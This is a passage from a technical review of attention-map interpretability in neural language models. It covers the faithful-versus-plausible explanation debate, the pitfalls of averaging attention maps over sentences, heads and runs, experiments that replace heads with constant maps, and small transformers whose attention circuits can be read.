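Erasing the largest weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one. But in about 84–90% of test cases in their main recurrent models, neither erasure changed the decision. They then erased weights one after another until the decision changed. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, cases where starting with the largest gradients needed fewer erasures than starting with the largest weights outnumbered the reverse by at least 1.6 to 1. In models with no encoder, ordering by attention weight did about as well as ordering by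 gradient, or better.

Some of the unchanged decisions probably come from repetition. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, so the classifier can reach the same decision without any one of them. "Tall man slowly" has only one subject, and no other word can replace it. Counting changed decisions can also miss real effects. If "man" loses its weight in the toy model, rescaling leaves 0.731 on "old" and 0.269 on "was". The probability of "tall" then falls from 0.75 to 0.53, so "man" clearly matters, but the decision doesn't change because "tall" is still the more probable word.

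### Four tests and a dispute about definitions

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but disputed their argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using other parameters. Jain and Wallace bypassed these parameters and chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention could provide an explanation even if it wasn't the only one.

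They proposed four tests:

- **Uniform weights.** They trained models in which every word got the same weight. On news topics, the F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, but on diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the two news datasets, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
- **Random starting points.** They trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, to see how much attention varies anyway. It varied little for film-review sentences but a lot for patients without diabetes.
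- **Borrowed weights.** They gave the recurrent model's weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On diabetes, this network scored 0.753 with the borrowed weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with uniform weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole new model to imitate the original predictions with attention as different as possible. It often succeeded, though with less extreme weights than Jain and Wallace had found. On film reviews, it reached an F1 score of 0.906 with clearly different attention, against 0.902 for the original.

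The simpler network usually did poorly with the adversary's weights, scoring 0.503 on diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention captures something real about which words matter. It does seem to capture something about the task, but a word can be useful to a second network even if the first did not rely on it. The test is therefore better evidence of whether the weights pick out informative words than of whether they are faithful. For the synthetic language, the corresponding result would be a map that agrees with the true dependencies.

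They conclude that the answer depends on how explanation is defined. If an explanation only has to be plausible, finding another one doesn't count against it. If it has to be the one faithful account of how inputs lead to outputs, the trained adversaries are a reason to doubt it. By this distinction, the remark that the subject "could suffice" for choosing a verb only offers a possible explanation, while the statement about how the model selects objects is a stronger claim.

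### Why choose attention over other measures

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone who wants to know which input words mattered would use attention. Saliency methods are designed for that purpose. The simplest to describe is occlusion, which compares the output f for the full input with the output after setting the vector of word i to zero:

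importance of word i = f(x₁, …, xₙ) − f(x₁, …, xₙ with xᵢ = 0)

The gradient of the chosen output with respect to the input covers the whole path between them, including every block and MLP. An attention weight covers one step, at which the vectors may already contain information from other words. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, because computing a gradient takes one extra line of code.

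Saliency also has problems. An input with a missing word may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone. One score per word is also an incomplete explanation, since it leaves out how words act together.

Bastings and Filippova do not object to studying what attention does. Lubana and colleagues recorded attention maps to follow how a model changes during training, which is a reasonable use of them. A saliency score for the verb, computed where the model predicts the object, would more directly address the narrower question of whether the verb determines the object.

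### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations is now standard. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, uses the two as dimensions for evaluating explanations. There is less agreement on how to measure faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes this as an open problem. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, treat attention maps as a source of hypotheses and interventions as the way to test them.

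*Learning to Explain* (2026) trains a system to predict, from attention patterns, which words people marked as important, and defends plausibility as the better standard for high-stakes uses. It argues against faithfulness tests on three grounds: deleting words creates unnatural inputs, models can compensate for what is missing, and there is no known correct explanation to compare with. The first objection is much weaker in a synthetic language, where one can swap a word for another with the same role. The other two remain, the third because knowing the rules of the language is not the same as knowing how a model applies them.

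Attention doesn't necessarily explain a prediction just because it contributes directly to it. In the toy model, the weight on "man" is part of the calculation, yet moving it to "was" doesn't change the probability of "tall". *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) describes a way of training attention to stay within chosen parts of a text, and concludes that there is "no gap between explanation and mechanism" because the attention contributes directly to the prediction. But attention contributes directly in every transformer, and it did in the recurrent classifiers of 2019. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that claims of inherent interpretability need to be verified like any other.

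### What carries over to next-token prediction

The definitions apply to any model, but the 2019 numbers do not transfer directly to transformers. Serrano and Smith say they did not test multi-head attention or self-attention, both of which transformers use.

The finding about encoders probably applies to transformers too. Jain and Wallace suspected that attention matched importance poorly because the recurrent vectors mix information from many words. Serrano and Smith found support for this, since decisions changed after fewer erasures when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words, and after fewer still with no encoder. In a transformer, only the first block reads unmixed vectors, as the models with no encoder did. This is a reason to prefer first-block maps, but even the simple encoders had correlations well below 1, and a transformer processes the first block's output much further.

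Alternative weights may be harder to find in these transformers than in classifiers. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that a classifier combines the 179 words of an average film review into a single number, which means many combinations will give the same result. At "slowly" in "tall man slowly", a head has three weights that sum to 1, so only two can vary freely. If the heads in Lubana and colleagues' model divide the residual stream in the usual way, each produces 64 numbers, which contribute to the probabilities of 200 verbs. Different weights will normally give a different output, unless the value vectors happen to line up or the difference doesn't affect later components, as in the toy model. This limits the alternatives within one trained model, but separately trained models can still reach equal predictions with different maps, as has happened with bracket languages.

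One explanation for the weak results on classifiers does not apply to next-token transformers. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) argues that attention over a single text works as a gate, letting more or less of each word through, and that its weights therefore do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. The argument fails for models that generate text, because their weights also depend on the current state of the output, just as a transformer's weights depend on the query at the current position. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, summarises the same study as finding that attention agreed with other importance measures and with human evaluation in tasks with two texts, but was not faithful in tasks with one. For translation, *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes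 earlier findings that attention correlates with the pairing of words that translate each other but does not reproduce that pairing faithfully.

Checking whether the model's top prediction changes is also a poor measure for next-token prediction, as Serrano and Smith recognised. If a verb permits 40 objects with equal probability, the model's top choice among them is almost arbitrary, and a tiny disturbance can change it. One has to compare the full probability distribution before and after the disturbance.

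The test with uniform weights would be easy to repeat on a synthetic language, but Lubana and colleagues report no such baseline. Uniform attention still moves information. At "slowly", it would give a weight of one third to "man", the only subject in "tall man slowly", so the MLP might be able to identify the subject from the average. If a model with uniform weights learned to match verbs with subjects as well as the original did, that accuracy would not require the sparse pattern in the published maps. Longer sentences with several nouns and verbs would be a harder test, because an average doesn't preserve which verb belongs to which subject unless the value vectors also encode position.

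## What averaging over sampled sentences keeps and removes

Each map that Lubana and colleagues interpret is a mean over 100 sentences with the same roles in the same order but different words. If the individual maps differ a lot, the mean may poorly describe how the model treats "tall man slowly", and readers can't tell from the mean how much the maps differ.

### The averaged map as an estimate

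Take one head of one trained model, and one template. The weight A_ij that position i gives to position j depends on the words that fill the template. If a program picks those words at random, A_ij varies from sentence to sentence around an expected value, E[A_ij | template]. The averaged map estimates this expected value from N sentences:

Ā_ij = (A_ij⁽¹⁾ + A_ij⁽²⁾ + … + A_ij⁽ᴺ⁾) / N

Its rows still sum to 1 and its masked entries are still zero, so it looks just like the map of a single sentence.

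Averaging over fillings of a template is reasonable because each position has the same role in every filling. In "eAdj16 subj102 adv9 verb64 in eAdj1 obj41", the second position always holds a subject, so the second column of the averaged map concerns subjects. Positions in ordinary text don't line up this way, so Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, had to put a separator token in the same place in every input before averaging maps over English sentences. Free samples from the grammar of Lubana and colleagues would also be awkward to average, because they range from 4 to 107 tokens, with a mean of about 10.

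Averaging also reduces the effect of chance features of single sentences. If "subj102" happens to attract 0.2 more attention than other subjects, a single sentence containing it is misleading, but it adds only 0.002 to a mean over 100 sentences with different subjects. The standard error, which measures how far the mean is likely to be from the expected value, is the standard deviation divided by √N. With 100 sentences, a standard deviation of 0.4 gives a standard error of 0.04. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation can't be above 0.5, and the standard error over 100 sentences is never much more than 0.05 for a given head.

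The mean is also the best single map, in a precise sense. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, compare a head's actual map A with an arbitrary fixed map P. If M is the expected map, and ‖·‖² stands for the sum of squared entries, then

E‖A − P‖² = E‖A − M‖² + ‖P − M‖²

The last term is zero only when P equals M, so M has the smallest expected squared error of any fixed map. The first term on the right is the variance of the head's attention, which is the error that remains when P equals M. The equation is therefore a reason to report both the mean and the variance. Li and colleagues add that the result concerns the reconstruction of attention weights. The model's loss also depends on the value vectors, the output matrices and the other heads.

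This precision applies to only one trained model. If the expected weight varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over three runs estimates the mean across runs with a standard error of about 0.12, however many sentences are sampled for each model.

### A mean that fits no sentence

If a head gives the subject a weight of 0.9 in half the sentences and 0.1 in the other half, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4. A hundred sentences are enough to place the mean between roughly 0.42 and 0.58, but no sentence has a weight in that range. Using 10,000 sentences would reduce the standard error to 0.004, but the mean would be no closer to the weight in any sentence. A second head that always gives the subject 0.5 would have the same averaged map, and a reader who sees 0.5 will probably imagine that head.

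Mean attention weights close to 0 or 1 are safer to interpret because they limit how many sentences can have very different weights. If the mean is 0.95, at most 10% of the sentences can have a weight of 0.5 or less. A mean of 0.5 sets no useful limit of this kind.

A second problem is that the mean weight times the mean value can differ from a head's mean output. Suppose a head at "slowly" affects a single number that makes the verb "walked" more likely. The value it copies from the subject is +1 for a person and −1 for an object, and half the subjects are people. The rest of its attention goes to words with a value of 0. If the head gives people a weight of 0.9 and objects a weight of 0.1, its output is 0.9 after "man" and −0.1 after "telephone", for a mean of 0.4. But the mean weight is 0.5 and the mean value is 0, so their product is 0. The table compares this head with three others.

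| Weight on people, objects | Value of people, objects | Output after people, objects | Mean weight | Mean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | +1, −1 | 0.9, −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | +1, −1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | +1, −1 | 0.1, −0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | +1, +1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four heads have the same averaged map. The first three separate people from objects equally well, since each head's two outputs differ by 1. The fourth head does not separate them at all, although its attention is identical to the second head's in every sentence.

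Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, give the general rule. Each attended word's average contribution is

mean weight × mean value + covariance of weight and value

The covariance is positive when a head attends more strongly in cases where the value is higher. In the table, it is 0.4, 0, −0.4 and 0.

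The size of this term in a real model has to be measured, and it seems to depend on what one wants to predict. Adler and colleagues average by word instead of by position. For example, they record the mean weight that "was" gives to "October" over a large body of text. Ignoring the covariance, they used these means to predict the average vector of each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens in every layer of several language models. For GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors (1 if they point the same way) stayed above 0.9 through the middle layers and above 0.75 in the last. Mean attention is therefore a good guide to a model's average behaviour.

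The average is a worse guide to individual predictions, at least in a mature model. Adler and colleagues also replaced the attention of every head with attention computed from such averages, in three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models. Early in training, the replacement did not change the loss on real text for frequent words. The loss with and without the replacement began to differ around the time the models learned induction, finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what followed it. The difference grew as attention became correlated with the values it moved.

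If small models trained on synthetic languages develop similarly, their averaged maps would become less representative as the models learned to use context. Lubana and colleagues expected meaningful maps "especially after the points of emergence", so averaging might work worst for the maps they most wanted to interpret. This is only an analogy, because their model has only two blocks and learns a different kind of text. Their average also discards more information than Adler and colleagues' average, which keeps a separate number for each pair of words.

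### Where the model looks and which word it finds

Averaging over fillings removes the particular words and leaves only their roles, so "tall man slowly" and "tall telephone slowly" have the same averaged map. That map can't explain why the model predicts different verbs after the two phrases.

An averaged attention map can show that the head usually attends to the subject's position when the model predicts the verb. The model needs this attention to use the subject's identity by the direct route, but the attention doesn't show which information the head copies. It may copy "subj102", the subject's class, or only the information that some subject has appeared. The last would help the model with grammar but not with type constraints.

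A head can use a word's identity even if its attention doesn't vary. A head that gives a weight of 0.9 to the subject's position in every sentence could still supply everything the model needs to choose a verb, because the value vector changes with the subject. So although a large variance would show that a head's attention depends on the words, a small one would not rule out that the head uses them.

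Li and colleagues have evidence that fixed attention can carry word identities. They trained language models in which some heads used fixed maps, then trained them further to recall the value paired with a given key in a list. After this further training on inputs with eight pairs, a model with fixed maps in some of its heads scored 54.4% on inputs with 64 pairs, while a model with ordinary attention and two models with some heads removed scored 26–29%. The heads with fixed maps evidently contributed something specific to the words in the input, but the result does not show that fixed maps can solve the task alone, because the remaining heads still had ordinary attention.

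### Averaging over templates, heads, blocks and runs

Averaging over different templates, rather than different fillings of one template, raises the problem of alignment again. In "tall man slowly walked", the adverb is in position 3 and the subject in position 2. In "man slowly walked", they are in positions 2 and 1. Suppose the adverb always gives the subject a weight of 0.9 and the verb always gives the adverb 0.1. The entry in row 3, column 2 is then 0.9 for the longer sentence and 0.1 for the shorter one, so averaging the two by position gives 0.5, even though neither weight ever changes. Averaging by role, with one entry for "adverb to subject", recovers the 0.9.

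Keeping the templates separate and comparing them is more informative. The subject is one position before the current token in "subj5 has" and two positions before it in "subj5 has pAdj7". A head that always attends to the previous token attends to the subject only in the first case, while a head that attends to subjects regardless of position does so in both.

Averaging over heads is harder to justify. Suppose one head copies +1 from the subject and another copies −1, and neither copies anything from other words. If they give the subject weights of 0.9 and 0.1, their outputs sum to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the weights are swapped, the sum is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The averaged map gives the subject 0.5 in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it whether the heads make "walked" more or less likely.

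Averaging over heads can also hide a specialised head. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) shows maps for GPT-2 and Llama models averaged over all heads in a layer, and after the first layer or two the dominant feature is attention to the first token. If only one head in a layer of 12 attends to the subject, with a weight of 0.9, the average weight on the subject is just 0.075. In a layer of four heads, the average would be 0.225, which is easier to see but could also result from all four heads giving the subject a weight of 0.225.

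Adler and colleagues directly tested averaging over blocks. Their predictions of average vectors became clearly worse when they replaced each layer's mean attention with a mean over all layers. The effect might be smaller in a model with two blocks than in one with dozens, but two maps fit comfortably on a page, so there is no reason to average them.

Researchers could match heads across training runs by comparing their averaged maps, then report how much the matched heads differ. Three separate maps, one from each run, would also show whether a pattern appears in every run, which their mean doesn't.

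### Measuring how much attention varies

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, designed a measure for exactly what the mean leaves out. They wanted to separate heads that respond to words from heads that respond only to positions. For each head, they compared the map of every sentence with the head's averaged map:

variability = Σ |A_ij − Ā_ij| / (2 × Σ A_ij)

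Both sums run over all sentences and all pairs of positions. The variability is 0 if the map never changes, and it can't exceed 1. A head that divides its attention between two words has a variability of 0.4 if it gives 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other in half the sentences and the reverse in the rest. If it always gives 0.5 to each, its variability is 0.

Vig and Belinkov used absolute differences because variance would have made some heads look less responsive than they were. Many heads in GPT-2 small, the model they studied, direct most of their attention to the first token, which received 57% of all attention on average. They excluded this attention as uninformative, which left some heads with very little. Suppose a head has 0.02 left and gives all of it to one of two words, depending on the sentence. The variance of each weight is then 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for a head that switches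 its full attention between the two words. The variability is 0.5 for both. It is debatable whether the two heads should count equally, since the first moves very little information about either word unless the value vectors are large.

Vig and Belinkov measured attention variability over the first ten tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and found many heads with low variability in the early layers. They also measured how much of each head's attention connects words in a dependency relation, such as a verb and its subject. Head 11 in layer 4 had the model's highest score, 0.42. Its attention also depended the most on position, with a variability of 0.004. This head attends to the previous token, and adjacent words in this corpus have a 42% chance of being in a dependency relation.

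An averaged map's agreement with grammar can mislead, because the attention pattern of the head that matched the grammar best barely depended on which words were in the sentence. If the maps that Lubana and colleagues averaged varied widely, such a head could not be the source of the links between adjacent words in their relative sentences, but low variability would not show that it was.

A related approach separates a head's attention into parts before examining it. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) splits first-layer attention into components that depend on position and on content, in models that add a position vector to each token vector. This method may suit the first block of Lubana and colleagues' model, which learns both kinds of vector, because no earlier layer has mixed information across tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li subtract a positional average from the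 attention maps of their grammar-trained models for a similar purpose.

### Reducing a map to a distance

Instead of keeping the whole averaged map, one can reduce each map to a single number and average that. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, measured how far away each head looks. For a sentence of L tokens, the attended distance is

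(1/L) × Σ |i − j| × A_ij

and they averaged this over sentences. Their models predict hidden words from the words on both sides, so a head can look forwards as well as backwards. They trained the models on ten million sentences from a probabilistic context-free grammar fitted to English, with an average length of about 25 tokens.

With this measure, the sentences don't have to line up or follow a template, because a distance of 2 means the same in a short sentence as in a long one. Zhao and colleagues compared models with 12 heads per block and 3, 6 or 12 blocks. In all of them, some first-block heads had an average distance below 3 tokens. Distances generally grew in later blocks, where some heads averaged more than 12. The pattern was nearly the same when the models were given real English sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed newspaper text.

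Zhao and colleagues showed that a transformer could carry out the inside-outside algorithm by processing increasingly long spans, one length per block. The growing distances loosely fit this construction. But in the construction every head in a block attends at the same distance, so it does not explain why distances differed within a block in the trained models.

A large average distance is also ambiguous. As Zhao and colleagues note, a head that gives half its attention to the first token and half to the last will score about 12 in a 24-token sentence, whichever token it attends from. Its attention would not depend on the sentence's structure. For comparison, even attention over 24 tokens gives an average distance of about 8.

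Using almost the same measure, Vig and Belinkov found a very different kind of long-distance head. Head 1 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small had the largest average distance of any head, 14.2 tokens, and its attention was sharply focused. It attends to words in repeated phrases, which can be far apart. The average distance alone would not distinguish it from a head that attends mostly to the two ends of a long sentence, but a few individual attention maps would.

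### Replacing attention with its average

A more demanding test is to put the averaged map back into the model and see how well the model still performs. Hassid and colleagues did this with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three families of models that read a whole text at once. They averaged each head's maps over a set of texts, then made the head use that constant map for every input. The value vectors still depended on the words. They kept the rest of the model frozen and trained a small classifier on its internal vectors for each of six tasks.

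Replacing every head lowered performance by 8% on average, relative to the original models with the same kind of classifier. Replacing half the heads hardly lowered it, and in some cases raised it. Those heads were chosen using a mixing weight, trained beforehand for each head, that measured how much the head benefited from its own attention. The results below are for the smaller RoBERTa model, and a perfect score is 1.

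| Attention maps | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Average of the head's own maps | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Fixed preference for nearby words | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Each word attends only to itself | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Attention output removed | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.09 |

The averages did much better than the other constant maps, so they contain something useful. They caused no loss in identifying parts of speech, the nearest English equivalent of roles, though a classifier can get most of those right without attention. The score fell most, by a third, on judging whether a sentence is acceptable English. That task depends on how the words of a particular sentence fit together, as type constraints do.

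The constant maps worked about equally well when Hassid and colleagues computed them from a different dataset, so the averages were stable, though incomplete. Models that were originally better lost more from the replacement, which suggests that the strongest models made more use of the differences between sentences.

Hassid and colleagues also tested the models on predicting hidden words, which is closer to next-token prediction than any of the six tasks. The damage was greater there, with log perplexity (the average loss per predicted word) rising by 1 to 1.5. They attribute this to specialisation, because the models had been trained on that task and might adapt less easily to a change. In support, they found that log perplexity rose by only 0.44 in ELECTRA, a similar model with a different training task. But ELECTRA was much worse at predicting hidden words to begin with, so it had less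 to lose. The rise of 1 to 1.5 seems more relevant than the 8% to what a next-word predictor needs.

Li and colleagues ran the experiment on next-token models. They trained a model with 144 heads on English web text, stopped halfway, replaced the maps of the lowest-variance heads with constant maps based on their averages, and then continued training. Replacing a quarter of the heads left perplexity (which goes up as predictions get worse) 0.77% higher than with ordinary attention, and replacing half left it 2.49% higher. Choosing the same number of heads in each layer at random nearly doubled the increase from replacing a quarter, so the variance does help to identify heads that an average can replace.

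These small losses are weaker evidence about the original maps than they appear, because the model had half its training left in which to adapt. When Li and colleagues instead replaced a quarter of the heads at the end of training, perplexity rose by 8.2%. In one comparison at the halfway point, the averages raised perplexity by 0.66%, and randomly generated constant maps raised it by just under 0.8%. Almost any fixed pattern will work with enough further training, so replacing heads at the end of training is the better test of whether the average described what the head had been doing.

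A head that spreads its attention over thousands of tokens has small weights and therefore a small variance, which complicates selecting heads by variance. The heads that Li and colleagues selected did spread their attention more widely than the others in the same layers. Replacing a low-variance head still tended to harm performance less after the researchers accounted for spread, so the variance measures more than spread.

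The same experiment would be easy to run on Lubana and colleagues' model, which has four heads. Averaging over a template gives each head a constant map for sentences of that form. Researchers could install these maps in the trained model, one head at a time and then all together, and measure how well it still matches verbs to subjects. If the matching survived, attention would not need to vary with the words, and the averaged maps would adequately describe where the heads attend. If it failed, that would show that matching verbs to subjects depends partly on the differences that averaging removed.

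### What to report with the mean

Alongside the mean, a study should at least report the spread of each important weight. If a weight has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the mean describes many sentences poorly. A histogram would show whether the weight's values fall into two groups or vary smoothly, and it would take up little space because only a few weights matter in each template. Each head should have its own map, labelled by block and training run.

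Single examples help too, as long as the reader knows how the researchers chose them. Vig and Belinkov ranked sentences by the largest weight each produced in a given head, and found a head that attends from an acronym to the phrase it abbreviates, apparently to find the next letters. Acronyms are rare, so the pattern would barely show in an average over ordinary sentences. *Talking Heads* (2024), a study of communication between layers, examines contexts in which a head puts at least half of its attention on one token. The method failed for one head, whose attention was too diffuse.

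Examples chosen for their large attention weights show a head's most extreme behaviour and can make the head seem more specialised than it is. A fair selection would also include some sentences picked at random and a few whose attention maps differ most from the mean.

For type constraints, it would be most useful to also group the sentences by the words in them. Lubana and colleagues' language has ten classes of entities, so 100 sentences contain about ten subjects from each class. With a standard deviation of 0.4, each class mean would have a standard error of about 0.13, so only the largest differences would be detectable. A thousand sentences would reduce the standard error to 0.04, and the program that generates the language can produce them with almost no compute. Differences between the class means would show that attention depends on the subject's class. If the means were equal, any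 information about the class would have to come from the value vectors or from another head.

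## Small models whose attention can be read

Researchers have trained several small transformers whose attention maps match the rules behind their data. They are the best support for Lubana and colleagues' expectation that a simple model will have meaningful maps. But a model can be simple in several ways, and each helps with a different part of reading the maps.

### What each kind of simplicity contributes

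In a model with a single block, each column of an attention map still refers to the word that labels it. A model with few blocks also has few routes from input to logits. If it has no MLPs, its logits are a sum with one term per route, and each route uses one head or none in each block. One block of two heads gives three terms, and two such blocks give nine. GPT-2 small without its MLPs would have 13¹² terms, or about 23 trillion.

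This sum is possible because the model has no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues use it in a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record its attention maps, then runs again with those maps held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. If positions are ignored, each head in a one-block model can then be described by two tables. One gives the attention score between any two tokens, and the other gives the effect of an attended token on the logit of each possible next token. Elhage and colleagues left out MLPs because they had much less success in understanding them, and they call this a major weakness of their work.

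When a model has few heads, it is less likely that one head obscures what another does. A head may put no weight on a token only because another head already attends to it and copies the same information. This can't happen in a model with a single head, but one head may not be enough to solve the task.

Using one token per word removes attention that arises from how a tokenizer splits words and is unrelated to the rules of the language. In English text, for example, the tokenizer splits "Ralph" into "R" and "alph" when no space comes before it, and Elhage and colleagues found heads that attended from "R" to an earlier "Ralph" and made "alph" more likely. A small vocabulary also keeps the two tables manageable. Each table has 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 370 million for the roughly 19,000 tokens in Lubana and colleagues' language, and 64 for eight tokens.

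Short sentences keep attention maps small. Each head has 28 unmasked weights for a seven-token sentence and 5,050 for a 100-token sentence. The information needed for a prediction is also less likely to appear in several places in a short sentence.

When the rules of a language are known, a researcher can work out which attention weights should be large and how good the predictions could be. Having known rules may be the most useful of the six properties, but it is a property of the data, not the transformer.

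### One circuit from scores to prediction

The width of a model's vectors also affects how easily the model can be read. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a model whose vectors have only two entries, so every internal state can be plotted as a point on a plane. The training sequences consist of the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. The token after a plus sign must be the most recent even number, and any token may appear elsewhere.

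The model has about 250 parameters, with one block, one head, an MLP with 32 hidden units and a context window of eight tokens. Training took 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop, and the error rate after plus signs fell from about 90% to nearly zero.

Mahajne and Moldwin trace the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 + through the model. The correct next token is 6. In the trained model, the token vectors of the even numbers are spread out, those of the odd numbers are bunched together, and the plus sign is far from both groups. This fits the rule, because the model has to distinguish 4 from 6 but seldom needs to distinguish 5 from 9. The position vectors are arranged in order from the first position to the last.

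The query of a plus sign has a high dot product with the keys of even numbers and a low one with those of odd numbers. Among the even numbers, later positions score higher. The attention scores below are made up, but they have the pattern that Mahajne and Moldwin plot. They are the final plus sign's row, after division by √d.

| Token | 4 | 1 | + | 4 | 6 | 9 | 5 | + |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
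| Score | 1 | −4 | −5 | 4 | 7 | −3 | −3 | −5 |
| Weight | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.950 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Suppose the value vector is (3, −1) for the 6 and (1, −1) for both 4s. The head's output is then about (2.90, −1.00). If the vector at the final plus sign is (0, −3), adding the output gives (2.90, −4.00).

The MLP and the output layer turn this point into probabilities. Because the point has only two coordinates, Mahajne and Moldwin could calculate the prediction for every point in the plane. In the upper half, the model doesn't strongly favour any number. The lower half contains a separate zone for each even number. All the plus signs start in the lower half, so the model already favours even numbers before the head's output is added. That output then moves the point into the correct zone. For example, if the zone for 4 covers first coordinates from 0 to 2 and the zone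 for 6 covers 2 to 4, the model predicts 6 at the point (2.90, −4.00).

The map alone shows that the head doesn't attend at a fixed distance, because the first plus sign attends two places back, to a 4, and the last attends three places back, to the 6. But the weight of 0.950 leads to a prediction of 6 only because the value vector of 6 points towards the zone for 6. Mahajne and Moldwin found that the value vectors lie in the same order as the zones, which an attention map can't show. The exact weight hardly matters, since with these made-up numbers any weight above 0.5 on the 6 gives the same prediction, as long as the rest is on the 4s.

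Mahajne and Moldwin plotted the queries, keys and values for all 96 combinations of token and position, so their account is not limited to one sequence. The MLP holds about two thirds of the parameters, but the model is still readable because a function of two numbers can be plotted. However, they studied only one trained model and did not intervene on it, and they say that two dimensions would not be enough for more complex rules.

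### Two heads and sixty sequences

A model can also have a small vocabulary and little data. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) uses a symbolic version of the indirect object identification test, in which a language model given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should predict "Mary". The symbolic version keeps only the names and two markers, one at the start and one before the answer. After "John Mary John" the answer is "Mary", and after "John Mary Mary" it is "John". Six names give 60 sequences. The models have no MLP and use vectors of eight numbers.

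A one-block model with a single head attended about equally to the first two names, copied both, and gave each a probability of about 50%. Its attention map is easy to read, and the reading is correct, but the model can't do the task.

With two heads, accuracy rose to 100%. One head attends about equally to the first two names in every sequence. Averaged over all inputs, the other head gives half of its attention to the third name and almost a quarter to each of the first two. Adhikari also plotted the two templates separately, which revealed a switch that the average hides. In each template, this head attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two differs from it, and this switching makes the head useful.

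Adhikari then examined what the heads add to the residual stream. The first head's output was closest to the sum of the two names' embeddings, and the second head's was closest to the right name's embedding minus the wrong one's. For example, if the first head adds 1 to the logits of both names, and the second adds 1 to the right name's logit and subtracts 1 from the wrong one's, together they add 2 to the right name's logit and 0 to the wrong one's. Adhikari notes that the two roles overlap, because the second head's output also has a component in the direction of the sum.

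Adhikari found further evidence that the heads differ by replacing the embeddings of all six names with their average, so that only position distinguished them. The first head still attended to the first two names, but the second now attended mainly to the third name, so its attention to the other name had depended on who was named.

Even in this model, an attention map with rounded weights can't be the whole mechanism. Suppose the second head gave 0.5 to the third name and 0.5 to the name that differs from it. Both heads would then copy one "John" and one "Mary" after "John Mary John", and also after "John Mary Mary". Only the positions of the copied names would differ. Without an MLP, a position adds the same amounts to the logits whichever name is there. If having the unrepeated name in second place favours "Mary" over "John", it also does so after "Mary John Mary", where the correct prediction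 is "John".

The solution must therefore depend on differences between the attention weights, though a reader would probably treat the weights as equal. Small differences can be enough. If a head adds 20 times the weight on each attended name to that name's logit, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 add 12 and 8. The first name then gets 98% of the two names' combined probability.

Adhikari also trained a model with two blocks of one head each, which did about as well. Its second-block map looks much like that of the second head in the one-block model, but the third name's position now already contains information that the first block gathered. When Adhikari subtracted the first block's output from the input to the second block's query computation, accuracy dropped by about 100%. Doing the same for the values lowered accuracy by about 93%, and for the keys by about 27%. The two models therefore solve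 the task in different ways despite their similar maps, and it took an intervention to tell them apart.

Adhikari could examine all 60 possible sequences, but every training batch also contained all of them. The model's perfect accuracy therefore doesn't show that it would handle a new pair of names.

### Attention-only models of English

Elhage and colleagues trained models with simple architectures on ordinary text rather than a simple language. In a one-block model, they found that the two tables of each head describe triples of an earlier token, the current token and a likely next token, such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay".

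The tables also explain some of the model's mistakes. One table determines how much "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the other determines which next tokens become more likely when they do. A single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore do the same for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors. These errors are stronger evidence for the explanation than a sensible-looking pattern, because an explanation that merely matched English grammar would not have predicted them.

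With two blocks, heads in the second block can use the output of heads in the first. The best-known example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. A head in the first block attends to the previous token and copies it, so each position holds information about the token before it. An induction head in the second block uses that information in its keys. When the current token is "A", the head's query matches the position just after the earlier "A". If there is no match, the head attends to the first token and adds little to the output.

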